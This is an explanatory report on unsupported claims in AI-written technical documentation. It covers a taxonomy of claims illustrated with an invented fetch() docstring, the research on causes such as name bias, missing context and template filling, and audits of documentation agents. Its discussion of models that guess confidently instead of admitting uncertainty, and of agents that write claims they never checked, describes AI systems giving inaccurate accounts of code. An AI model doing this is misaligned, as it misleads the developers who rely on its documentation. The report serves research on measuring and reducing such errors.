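# Hallucination in generated technical documentation: how unsupported claims about code arise and how they are measured

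## When is a statement about code unsupported?

Technical documentation explains software to its users or developers. Its smallest common form is the docstring, a description attached to one function or class that usually covers its purpose, parameters, return value and the errors it raises. A code summary does a similar job in running prose, often for someone reading unfamiliar code. Reference pages and guides are for people who use the finished product, and a repository wiki describes a whole codebase. Language models now write all of these. *Remember Your Trace* (2026), a study of documentation for whole repositories, describes the commercial wiki generator DeepWiki as widely used in industry, and *CodeWiki* (2025) lists several open-source tools that turn a repository into a wiki, tutorial or README file.

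A model can describe a piece of code in one pass, given only the snippet that a developer or their editor supplies. Any claims in the description about the rest of the program then come from the snippet or from patterns the model learned in training.

The alternative is an agent, a model that works in a loop and calls tools to search and open files before it writes. *DocAgent* (Yang, Simoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Meta. It first parses the repository and sorts the components so that each function comes after the functions it depends on. A "Reader" then determines what further information the description needs, and a "Searcher" retrieves it, for example the source of a called function or the places where other code uses the component. A "Writer" drafts the docstring, and a "Verifier" approves it or sends it back. The Verifier checks the docstring for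 information value, level of detail and completeness, but not for truth. Agents also maintain documentation for end users. In *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from open-source projects, an agent receives a repository and either a code change or a report of a documentation gap. It explores the files with command-line tools, then edits the documentation or leaves it unchanged if no edit is necessary.

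### Seven claims about one function

A claim is one statement in a document that can be true or false of the software. A claim is *supported* if the code shows it to be true, *contradicted* if the code shows it to be false, and *undecidable* if the available code is not enough to tell. A claim is *unsupported* if it is either contradicted or undecidable.

The Python function below and its docstring are invented, and the docstring is an example of what a model might generate. The helper `get`, defined elsewhere in the repository, sends one request and returns the response.

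```python
def fetch(url, retries=3):
    """Written for the nightly sync job. Waits longer after each failure.

Args:
        url: The address to request.
        retries: How many more times to try after a failure (three by default).
        timeout: Time limit for each request.

    Returns:
        The body of the first successful response.

    Raises:
        ConnectionError: If every response is unsuccessful.
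    """
    for _ in range(retries):
        response = get(url)
        if response.ok:
            return response.body
    return None
```

| Claim | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| `url` is the address requested | Supported | The loop passes `url` to `get` |
| It returns the body of the first successful response | Supported | The first OK response ends the loop, and the function returns its body |
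| After a failure it retries three more times | Contradicted | The loop runs three times in all: one attempt and two retries |
| It takes a `timeout` | Contradicted | The signature has two parameters, `url` and `retries` |
| It waits longer after each failure | Contradicted | Each new attempt starts as soon as the previous one has failed |
| It raises `ConnectionError` if every response is unsuccessful | Contradicted | It returns `None` after the loop |
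| It was written for a nightly sync job | Undecidable | No line of the function bears on why anyone wrote it |

The `ConnectionError` claim is about responses that arrive but are unsuccessful, and for those `fetch` returns `None` instead of raising an error. If the network is down, `get` might well raise an error of its own, and `fetch` would let it through, but the claim doesn't cover that case. A programmer who trusts the docstring will write an error handler for unsuccessful responses, and the handler will not run when one arrives.

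False claims are of two kinds. A *fabrication* concerns something that does not exist, such as an invented parameter, command or class. The `timeout` is a fabrication, and a call that uses it fails at once. A *distortion* is a false claim about something that does exist. The number of retries is a distortion, and so is the `ConnectionError` claim, since both the exception class and the end of the loop are real. The growing wait could be classed as a fabrication, because the capability is invented, or as a distortion, because the loop it falsely describes is real.

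Liu, Silva and colleagues found the same unclear boundary when they audited agents' work. They separated "fabricated content" (invented classes, flags and endpoints) from "technical inaccuracies" about scope, defaults, lifecycle or compatibility. One agent, documenting the Kubernetes package manager Helm, wrote that Helm 4 uses Server-Side Apply by default when it installs or upgrades releases. This is true of new installations, but releases created with Helm 3 keep the older client-side method after an upgrade unless the user switches. The auditors classified the sentence as an inaccuracy because the feature exists, but conceded that one could reasonably call it a hallucination. The agent also explained the distinction correctly later in the same document. Judging each claim separately, rather than giving the document a single verdict, can record both the false claim and its correction.

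### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

"Hallucination" is the usual word for unsupported statements about code, but researchers disagree on its scope. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) study generated code in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*. They apply the term to non-existent functions and parameters and to misrepresented interfaces, but not to plain syntax errors. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) reserve it for output that is confident yet unfounded, as opposed to an ordinary mistake, and admit that the two are hard to tell apart. Someone reading a docstring can check whether the code supports a sentence, but can't tell an unfounded claim from an ordinary mistake, because that depends on how the model produced the sentence.

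The most common subdivision, into *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucinations, comes from research on summarizing news. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), an intrinsic hallucination misuses information from the source document, and an extrinsic one adds information that is not there. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gave the terms their now standard meanings. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output can be neither supported nor contradicted by it, and may be true. These definitions correspond to *contradicted* and *undecidable*, respectively. *HalluLens* (2025) later redefined an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data.

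The older definitions can lead to different classifications of the same claim about code, which rarely happens with news. A news article that does not mention a vaccine trial leaves open whether there was one. A function signature like that of `fetch` lists every parameter, so a parameter missing from it does not exist. The `timeout` claim is therefore extrinsic by the 2020 definition, since nothing in the source introduces it, and intrinsic by the survey's, since the source rules it out. Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024), in *ETF*, adopt the survey's wording for code summaries, but their method treats a sentence as a source of extrinsic hallucination when it mentions a code entity (a named part of a program) that they cannot match to the code. One of their examples is a Java method, `getJobID()`, that takes a job name and returns -1. The model wrote that the method connects to a database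 and looks up the job. Nothing in the code matches the database, which suggests an extrinsic hallucination, but the method body rules out a lookup, which suggests an intrinsic one. Published counts of the two types are comparable only if the studies classified such cases in the same way.

Researchers also disagree about whether an undecidable claim is an error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) counts a text as hallucinated only if at least one of its claims is false, and labels a claim that nobody can evaluate "unknown". *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. Its three annotators reviewed 300 generated summaries of Python and Java functions and marked down any purpose or usage context that the code could not verify. The paper calls this "a more deceptive form of factual error" than a misreading of the code, because it presents an ungrounded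 statement to the developer as fact. The claim about the nightly sync job might be right, but a model given only `fetch` had no grounds for it, and the reader cannot tell whether it was a guess. It seems best to count undecidable claims and report them separately from contradicted ones, so that readers can recompute the total under either definition.

### What counts as evidence

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination assumes a single explicit input, which documentation seldom has. Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue that judging whether a statement is a hallucination always depends on three choices: a reference world that determines what is true, the part of it that the model could see, and a policy for when sources conflict. For a claim about software, the reference can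 be the function alone, the whole repository, the running program or the developer's intention, and the same sentence can count as a hallucination under one but not another.

The function alone is the easiest evidence to check, but it is often not enough. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to find mismatches between functions and their documentation. In the Python library Requests, the tool examined a function whose docstring reads "Pretty-print the bug information as JSON". The body prints whatever another function, `info()`, returns. The model could not tell from this whether `info()` returns bug information, so the tool reported an inconsistency. `info()` does return bug information, so the claim is undecidable from the function alone but supported once the reader opens `info()`. Code outside the function can also show that a claim is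 wrong. Bae and colleagues describe a summary that gave the wrong type for `key_prefix`, an error that can be seen only in the definition of `key_prefix` elsewhere in the project. About 86% of the functions in their benchmark depend on other code in this way, and so does `fetch`. If a strict judge did not know that `get` sends a single request, it would have to allow that `get` might count failures and slow down, and the claim about longer waits would be undecidable.

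Running the program gives another kind of evidence. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024) describes a method that generates tests from a comment and runs them. For `fetch`, a tester could replace `get` with a version that always fails and would count three calls. However, tests check only the cases somebody tries, and they can fail for reasons unrelated to the comment, such as a fault in the execution environment.

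None of this evidence shows what the developer intended. *Developer-Intent Driven Code Comment Generation* (2023) uses a taxonomy that sorts comments by whether they explain what a method does, why it exists, how to use it, how it works inside, or which conditions hold before and after it runs. The claim about the nightly sync job is a "why" claim, so a commit message or a colleague who remembers the reason might confirm it, but the loop's code cannot.

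The intended behavior can also conflict with the code. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, wrote a small access-control program whose `is_allowed` method goes through the rules in the order supplied and returns the first match. The intended contract was that priority decides, and that at equal priority a "deny" beats an "allow". This contract appeared only in the written description. Asked to add a method that honored it, a weak coding agent failed in all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. They got the same result on two other small programs built the same way. The behavior of `is_allowed` contradicts the sentence about priority, but that sentence was the most useful one in the documentation because nobody could have recovered it from the code.

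*Contradicted* means that the document and the code disagree, whichever of them is wrong. Xu and colleagues make this point about a TypeScript function whose comment says it returns the highest index plus one, when it actually returns the highest index. Either the comment is wrong or the code fails to add one. In `fetch`, whoever gave the `retries` parameter a default of three may well have wanted three retries and miscounted the loop. In that case the docstring describes the intended function and the code has a bug. The docstring is still contradicted, because a caller gets what the code does, but the right fix might be to change the code.

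### Stale claims and omissions

Some contradicted claims were once true. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, searched Linux kernel comments for names of functions that no longer exist. One comment, written in January 2010, refers to `hw_perf_group_sched_in()`, which was then in the same file. A developer removed the function that April but left the comment, which became a stale claim. Another comment, from 2021, mentions `plug_ctx_cmp()`, which developers had refactored into a function with another name in 2018, so the comment was already out of date when it was written. Both comments name functions that are missing from the current code, and only the version history distinguishes the stale claim from the one that was never true.

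A verdict therefore holds for one version of the code. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, ties each claim to a fingerprint of the content it was checked against. After a change, the system reports the claim as unaffected, affected or unprovable. The line about `timeout` in the docstring of `fetch` was false from the start, because no earlier version accepted that argument. If one had, the line could be a leftover from that version.

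An omission is different again, because it contains no claim to judge. The docstring never mentions that `fetch` can return `None`, which is probably the fact a caller needs most. Omissions are normal in documentation. *SPRING-5* (2026) cites an analysis of nine libraries in which 5,334 parameters had a rule about their use, and for 86.2% of them the rule appeared only in the code. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a deployed system in which more than 90% of the documentation gaps that agents found in one service were missing text, rather than stale, contradictory or ambiguous text or broken links. The paper cautions that a service whose configuration changes quickly may look different.

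Many omissions are harmless, since documentation is supposed to be shorter than code. A checker that treats them as errors flags too many functions to be useful. When Xu and colleagues used ordinary prompts to ask language models for inconsistencies, the models flagged over 90% of functions in most tests, largely because they counted undocumented details as inconsistencies. The tool that Xu and colleagues built discards these "under-promises". It keeps "over-promises", where the documentation describes behaviour that the code lacks, and "direct mismatches", where the two conflict.

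### Claim precision, coverage and relevance

Errors and omissions need separate measures. *Claim precision* is the share of a document's claims that are supported. *Coverage* is the share of what should be documented that the document addresses. Yang and colleagues call it completeness and compute it as the proportion of required sections present in a docstring. *Relevance* is how closely a document keeps to the code or question it is meant to address, whether or not its claims are true.

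For the `fetch` docstring, claim precision is 2 of 7, or about 29%. Leaving out the undecidable claim raises it to 2 of 6, or 33%. The gap is small here, but it widens with every sentence a model adds about purpose or history, so anyone publishing a precision figure needs to explain how they counted undecidable claims.

Claim precision does not measure what a document leaves out. *VeriGraph* (2026) evaluates data-analysis agents with a similar metric, the "grounding rate", which is the share of claims in an answer that the recorded evidence supports. Because this rate covers only the claims an answer makes, the paper also reports scores for correctness and completeness. If the `fetch` docstring were cut down to its two supported claims, its claim precision would be 100%, but callers would still not learn about `None`.

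## Why do models describe behaviour that the code does not have?

Five of the seven claims in the `fetch` docstring are unsupported, and they may have different causes. A parameter called `retries` suggests a number of retries, regardless of how the loop uses it. Many network functions accept a `timeout` and wait longer after each failure, so a model that learned from thousands of them may describe both features whether or not the code has them. A heading for errors may lead the model to list an error under it. The claim about the nightly sync job gives the function a purpose, which the code does not specify.

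Researchers have looked for causes like these in two ways. Some read false descriptions and infer what probably caused the errors. Maharaj and colleagues did this for summaries of Java methods by seven models, and Kang, Milliken and Yoo did it for Java comments by a model they call GPT-3 in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*. Others change one thing in the code and measure how the output changes. Only such an experiment can show that a suspected cause has an effect, and most so far concern names.

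### Names that suggest something else

IBM's Granite-20B described `getJobID()`, the method that only returns -1, as a database lookup that stores a "jobStatus" in a variable. Maharaj and colleagues attribute this error to the method's name. A method called `getJobID` usually does look up a job, and the model described that usual behaviour. They call this *name bias* and distinguish three sources of it, the names of variables, functions and libraries.

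The invented status may also be due to "exposure bias", which Gao and colleagues list among the causes of hallucination in code tasks. A model is trained to continue text written by people, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes in it. Once the model had written that the method finds a job, it was natural to add what happens to the result.

Smaller parts of a name can mislead too. Llama 3 70B summarized a method that creates a column with `new ColumnInt16(_columns.size(), name, _offset)`, and wrote that the column receives "the given name and size (16 bits)". But the first argument is the number of existing columns. The model seems to have joined the word `size` to the 16 in the class name. In another case, a method called `retrieveTransactions` could throw a `HubException`, and a model produced a "Hub" API and a "Hub database" from that one word.

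These cases can't show how much the name mattered, because nobody gave the model the same method under a different name. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* by renaming functions, parameters and local variables without changing what the program does. One version of each program had placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and another had names from a randomly chosen, unrelated piece of code. The model then saw the program and had to choose the correct description from two, one of that program and one of the code that had supplied the names.

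| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Names from unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models scored almost as well without the names in the code, so the code's structure was evidently enough for them to tell two unrelated descriptions apart. The same models' scores fell by 20 to 25 percentage points when the names were misleading, so their mistakes came from giving the names too much weight rather than from being unable to follow the code.

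When the models wrote their own summaries of code with the misleading names, the summaries resembled the description of the unrelated code more than chance would explain, but they resembled the correct description more. Of the individual names, the function's own name had the largest effect, although it appeared only about once per snippet. Shen and colleagues also told the models that someone might have altered the names and asked them to substitute placeholders before summarizing. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

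One side experiment suggests that a model may need little of the code to write a short summary. Researchers shuffled all the tokens of each program into random order, which destroys its logic, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo for a one-sentence summary. The score for word overlap with a human description fell from 18.75 to 15.04, about the same as for intact code with placeholder names. This score is crude and may reward a summary that only has the right topic. Still, a model can apparently identify a function's topic from the words in its code alone.

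Names seem to matter less when a few lines of code are enough to determine the answer. Shen and colleagues picked 317 variables whose type followed from nearby code, for example from a literal value or an arithmetic operation, and gave each a name that suggested a different type. None of the three models they tested did significantly worse with the misleading names than with the original ones.

Names also help models describe code. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, removed the names from a Python class that implements Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o identified the game and explained how a player wins. Without them, it described the code line by line, as updates to a grid and increments to neighboring cells, and never mentioned a game. Across all the classes, the average score for GPT-4o's summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 on a 100-point scale, and the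 score for DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o itself graded the summaries. On solutions to programming contests, where variables tend to have one-letter names anyway, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. The scale combines accuracy, clarity and how well a summary captures the code's purpose, so the drop does not mean that the summaries became false. The Minesweeper summary left out the purpose of the class, which is a different fault from the one in the `getJobID` summary.

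Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may check names against code more carefully. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 overrode misleading names in every test on readable JavaScript, though he ran each of those tests only once. On obfuscated code, the model kept the wrong names in its reconstruction, usually next to comments that described the operation correctly.

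### Code that the model has not seen

A description often depends on code that the model was not given. Kang and colleagues give the example of a method that returns a `Node` object. GPT-3 wrote that the object includes start and end locations in the source code, but the class that defines `Node` has no fields for them. Programs that analyze source code often store such locations in their nodes, so the guess was reasonable for nodes in general.

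Kang and colleagues put this error in a category called "lacking code context", one of the two most common in their sample. They separate it from a related error, which they call a hallucinated reference because it can send a developer looking for something that doesn't exist. For a method named `getOptions`, the model wrote that the list contains everything added with `addOption(Option)`, but the relevant classes have no `addOption`. The cause looks much the same as for `Node`. Java classes often pair a method that returns a list with one that adds to it, and the model's input did not show that this class was an exception.

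Giving the model more context should help, but it is hard to say how much is enough. To correct the claim about `Node`, a model might need the whole class. The method being described also calls methods of other classes, and each of those may call more. An agent can open the files itself, but it may not do so.

With a public library, the model may not need the file, because it may have learned the library during training. How well it learned the library depends on how often the library appeared in the training data. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) measured this with CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks. In each task, a model had to complete a call to a particular operation of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. A call was valid if its arguments fitted the operation's real signature. The paper also counted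 how often each operation occurred in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models.

| Occurrences in The Stack v2 | GPT-4o, valid calls | StarCoder2-15B, valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 93.7% | 88.8% |
| 11 to 100 | 78.7% | 57.3% |
| 10 or fewer | 38.6% | 24.7% |

The models typically failed by calling operations that do not exist, passing wrong arguments, or calling the wrong operation. Giving GPT-4o documentation raised its result on the rarest operations to 47.9%. However, StarCoder2-3B's rate of valid calls to common operations fell from 84.4% without documentation to 67.3% when half of the retrieved pages were irrelevant. When the search always found the right page, a prose description raised the same model's average from 41.8% to 53.2%, while a list of required and optional arguments raised it to 86.8%.

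CloudAPIBench dates from 2024 and concerns writing code, so its percentages do not carry over to current models or to docstrings, but the pattern is still relevant to documentation. A model that describes a function built on a rarely used cloud service has to rely on what it learned about that service in training, or produce a guess. A company's private code is harder still, since it may not have been in the training data, and Gao and colleagues name private codebases and proprietary interfaces as places where hallucination is more likely. The helper `get` in the `fetch` example is private code of this kind, and its name is so common that a model can draw on many unrelated functions called `get`.

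### Logic misread in full view

Models can also describe behaviour incorrectly when the relevant code is in the prompt. Kang and colleagues describe a method whose parameter `a` is the shape parameter of a Gamma distribution. The method returns `NaN` ("not a number") if `a` is zero or negative. GPT-3 correctly identified `a` as the shape parameter but wrote that the method throws a `MathException` if `a` is not positive, even though the prompt included the lines that contradict this. The `ConnectionError` claim in the `fetch` docstring is the same kind of mistake.

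Kang and colleagues call this type "code mischaracterization", and it is the other common type in their sample. They conclude that if a model can misdescribe a single method when given its full code, supplying the surrounding methods may not be enough to make the description correct.

The one-line body of another method, `getString`, takes an object from a database result and treats it as text. Granite-20B wrote that the method "first checks if the ResultSet object is null" and throws an `SQLException` if so. The line contains no such check, and if the result were null, Java would raise a `NullPointerException` instead. Maharaj and colleagues classify this error as insufficient knowledge because they think the model did not understand `SQLException`. It could equally count as misread logic, since the line itself is enough to refute the claim.

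Their example of an error caused by complex code is milder. The method borrows a connection from a pool and runs an operation with it. If the operation fails with a particular exception, the method sets a variable `success` to false and, if the connection is not null, returns it to the pool as broken. CodeLlama-7B wrote that the method returns the connection this way if `success` is false, but the code tests whether the connection is null. Because `success` is false only after that exception, the summary and the code differ in effect only when there is no connection to return. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether such a sentence is a false claim or a loose paraphrase.

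Maharaj and colleagues use "complexity" broadly, to cover long code, code with a large vocabulary of operations, and code with many branches or calls to distant methods. Their explanation is that such code gives the model more to keep track of, and they suggest that misunderstood instructions also play some part.

Models may also misread code because it looks familiar and they give the usual description. In *Hallucinations in LLM-based Code Summarization*, Wan, Feng and colleagues (2026) altered the semantics of code snippets to provoke logical errors. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, hallucinated in 17% of its summaries of the original code and 97% of its summaries of the altered code. That would fit a model that describes what such code normally does. Because the alterations were meant to cause errors, the 97% measures how vulnerable the model is, not how often it hallucinates on ordinary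 code.

### Comments and unwritten intentions

Code usually contains some prose, and a model may rely on it even when it is wrong. In one case that Maharaj and colleagues collected, Llama 3 70B inferred from a commented line that a variable named `property` held a list of key-value pairs. The variable actually held an alphanumeric string followed by one or more semicolons. This category of error also includes reliance on log messages and outdated comments. Sun and colleagues found Linux kernel comments that mention functions that no longer exist, and such comments could mislead a model in the same way.

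A model should not ignore comments altogether. In Arman and Molybog's access-control program, for instance, the priority rule appeared only in the written description. When a comment conflicts with the code, the model therefore has to determine whether the comment is outdated or the code has a bug, and the available code is often not enough to tell.

When the intention is not written down anywhere, the model has only the code to work from. Kang and colleagues give the example of a Java method that sets the compression method for 7z archives. The developer's comment lists four methods as "currently" supported. GPT-3 saw the code without that comment and wrote that the compression method can be any of the options in `SevenZMethod`, the library's list of methods, which has more than four entries. Neither the Java method nor its class shows the restriction, and Kang and colleagues find it hard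 to imagine what context would have prevented the error.

They classify it as a "hallucinated intent", though the label does not fit perfectly. Which compression methods work is a fact about the library's behavior, and a developer could presumably discover it by trying an unsupported one. The word "currently" is closer to pure intention, because it implies that the developers may add more methods, which no test could confirm.

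### What the counts of causes can show

Maharaj and colleagues turned their examples into a taxonomy and asked the annotators, who were all experienced in Java, to assign a cause to each hallucination. The annotators attributed 52.1% to code complexity, 13.2% to name bias, and the remaining 34.7% to either insufficient knowledge or misleading natural language in the code.

The seven models behind these figures were small (7 to 70 billion parameters) and are now old. They came from the Granite, Llama 3, CodeLlama and Mistral families. Current models are much better at following program logic, so complexity probably causes a smaller share of their errors. Unseen code and unrecorded intentions would then cause a larger share, because a model that reads code better still lacks that information. This is a guess, and the 2024 shares can't confirm it.

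The annotators also had to infer each cause from the finished text. With a method as short as `getJobID`, the name is the only plausible cause. With a long method, an annotator who finds a false sentence will tend to attribute it to the length, even if the method's name misled the model. The experiments by Shen and colleagues show that names can influence a model that can do the task without them, and an annotator looking at a single summary could not notice this. The 13.2% may well be too low for that reason.

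Comparing the two taxonomies doesn't resolve the matter. Kang and colleagues have no category for names, and they could not have observed misleading comments because they removed the comments before prompting the model. They might have filed `getJobID` under code mischaracterization. Both studies found that the models of that time often misdescribed code in full view.

### An entry for every heading

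Most documentation follows a template, such as the headings of a Python docstring or the tags `@param`, `@return` and `@throws` in a Java comment. If a function raises no errors, its "Raises" section should be empty. A model that has to fill in the template may list an exception anyway, and a common exception class is the easiest to produce.

A prompt can push a model to invent behaviour by requiring information that the code does not contain. Maharaj and colleagues prompted for a "detailed summary" with sections on a method's inputs and outputs, its "business purpose", and what it does in detail. One method always returned -1, so its code showed no business purpose. The model could have written that the method looked like an unfinished placeholder, but it wrote about a database instead, which gave it something to put in every section.

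A form can have this effect even when it is not in the prompt. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-3 only a method and a request for a comment, but the false claim about the `MathException` still appeared under a `@throws` tag, presumably because the Java comments in the training data so often have one. Gao and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, gives no explicit signal about what the model must *not* write. A model that imitates complete docstrings learns what a full form looks like without learning why a careful author left a heading out.

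All of this remains an inference. Neither study compared prompts with and without the headings, so neither can separate the effect of the headings from that of the method's name or the model's general tendency to elaborate. Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could ask the same model to document functions that raise no errors, once under a prompt that requires a "Raises" section and once under one that makes it optional, and count the invented exceptions. They would have to control for length, because a longer docstring makes more claims and so has more chances to be wrong.

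### Guessing instead of leaving a gap

In most of these cases the model could have left out the doubtful claim or written that the code did not settle the question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' tendency to guess instead to how they first learn from text and how developers test them afterwards.

The part about learning compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Suppose a model has to sort a mixture of true statements and plausible false ones. Any model that writes text can do this by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability, so a model that almost never wrote false statements would be very good at sorting. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in sorting, apart from some correction terms. Where sorting is hard, a model that has learned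 to match its training text and always gives an answer cannot avoid errors in writing.

Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. Their standard example is a person's birthday, which nobody can derive from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Many facts about software are just as arbitrary. No general rule determines whether a helper function accepts a `timeout` or what a cloud service's third argument is called. This account would predict the steep drop that Jain and colleagues found for rarely seen operations.

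Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the versions that guess.

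The argument about exams carries over fairly well to documentation. Leaving an entry out of a docstring is like leaving an exam question blank. If graders notice missing entries more easily than false ones, a model scores better by filling the entry in. Kalai and colleagues studied general benchmarks, so it is unknown how strongly this incentive has shaped the way models write documentation.

Models often carry some information about their own uncertainty. Jain and colleagues used the probability a model assigned to its output to decide when it should look up the documentation, and they also tried checking the names it produced against an index of real operations. Looking up documentation only when necessary raised GPT-4o's share of valid calls by 8.2 percentage points. Readers of a docstring never see these probabilities, and a claim the model rated only slightly more probable than the alternatives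 is worded as confidently as one it rated almost certain.

Current models differ widely in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm reports the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) puts this share at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Since the share varies this much among leading models, frequent guessing can't be a fixed property of the technology, and developers can presumably train much of it away.

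These figures come from questions that a model has to answer from memory, so they are not error rates for documentation. A model that documents a function has at least part of the answer in its input. A model that readily answers "I don't know" when it can't recall a fact might still miscount the attempts in the `fetch` loop, because nothing signals that it has misread the code.

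## Why do agents that can read the whole repository still guess?

An agent that documents `fetch` can open the file that defines `get` instead of guessing how `get` works. It can also search for the code that calls `fetch` and run the loop to count the attempts. If missing context were the main cause of unsupported claims, agents should make few of them.

DoGBench, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, suggests that agents still guess even when they can read the whole repository. Liu and colleagues also audited 1,267 documentation patches, which are sets of proposed edits, from seven agents. Each agent used a different model: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the Chinese models GLM 5.2, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.7 Code. The agents worked on a copy of the repository without internet access and had one attempt at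 each task. The auditors had each finished patch and a log of the agent's steps, so they could often tell whether the agent had looked at the code that would have corrected a false sentence.

Two of the benchmark's authors work for Promptless, which builds documentation agents and so has a commercial interest in how well general-purpose agents do this work. Newer models have appeared since the audit, including the two in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), and there seem to be no public DoGBench results for them yet.

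### False claims about real features

Fabricated content, which includes invented interfaces, behaviour, version requirements and guarantees, appeared in 6.1% of the patches. Technical inaccuracies appeared in 36.6%, and examples that would fail or show the wrong call appeared in 2.5%. A patch could have more than one of these labels.

These figures are shares of patches, so they are a poor measure of claim precision. A patch with one wrong default among fifty true sentences counts as inaccurate, just like a patch that is wrong throughout.

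The low rate of fabrication is roughly what one would expect from agents that can search, since a single text search usually shows whether a flag or class exists. Finding out when a default applies can be harder, because the agent may have to read several branches of the code and know which software versions reach each one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's Helm 4 patch contains an error of this harder kind, presenting the default for new installations as the default for upgrades too. A search for "Server-Side Apply" would not have revealed the error, because the feature exists. Liu and colleagues saw the same problem in many patches, where the agent found behaviour that holds under narrow conditions and presented it as general. A call to `fetch` with a `timeout` fails the first time anyone tries it, but the claim about Helm 4's default is true for everyone who installs it from scratch, so readers may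 take a long time to notice the error.

People make similar mistakes. Liu and colleagues list four patches that people wrote and maintainers merged despite a serious defect. One of them, for the Python data-loading library dlt, tells readers to tidy up a table in the Iceberg format by calling `optimize.compact()`. That call follows the style of Delta, a rival format, and doesn't exist in the supported version of the Iceberg library that the auditors checked. The writer apparently assumed that one library works like the other. The audit gives no error rate for human writers, so we can't tell from it whether agents make such mistakes more often.

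### What the agents looked at

Liu and colleagues read the agent's log for every material problem in a patch and assigned each problem one or more causes. Five of these causes directly affect whether the text is true. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Cause in the log | Share of patches | How it could happen with `fetch` |
|---|---|---|
| The agent missed the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption | 33.1% | It never opens `get` and assumes that `get` waits longer after each failure |
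| It overgeneralized or misread partial evidence | 26.3% | It finds a call to `fetch` in a nightly sync script and concludes that someone wrote `fetch` for that job |
| It found the correct fact, then dropped or contradicted it in the text | 6.4% | It works out that the loop makes three attempts, then writes "three retries" |
| It trusted the wrong source | 5.7% | It copies `timeout` from an outdated guide |
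| It checked the form of the text but not the claim | 3.9% | It confirms that the docstring displays properly and stops there |

In the most common of these cases, the agent had usually found something relevant but stopped before it reached the implementation, schema, test or public contract that settled the question. It then completed the explanation with a convention that sounded reasonable. GPT-3 similarly guessed that a `Node` object stores its location in the source code, but it could not open the class that defines `Node`, whereas these agents could have opened the file they needed.

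Overgeneralizing is a different fault because the agent has read relevant evidence but treats one branch, one example or one way of deploying the software as a rule. More searching would help only if the agent found a counterexample and recognized it as one. The Helm patch is hard to classify because its later text explains the exception. The agent had the right information by the time it finished, but it still left the false sentence at the top.

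The percentages cover every kind of material problem, including omissions, so the 33.1% is not the share of patches in which an assumption produced a false claim. The causes also overlap. A language model seems to have done at least part of the labelling. Liu and colleagues describe prompting a judge model to find wordy patches, and the 7.6% that it flagged matches the rate in their list of failures. They report checking the benchmark's scoring against human judgment, but not the causes. Still, a log is better evidence of why an error occurred than a finished text is. The annotators for Maharaj and colleagues had to infer from a summary why it was wrong, but a log can show directly that an agent never opened a file.

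In most cases, the evidence an agent needed was probably in the repository. Liu and colleagues reviewed 683 logs from the hardest tasks, those on which no agent produced a patch fit to merge. Agents tried to reach the internet in 73 of these runs, mostly to install software or run formatting checks. Only 10 runs included a search for outside information that a correct patch required. This count may understate the need, since an agent that did not realize it lacked something would not have looked for it.

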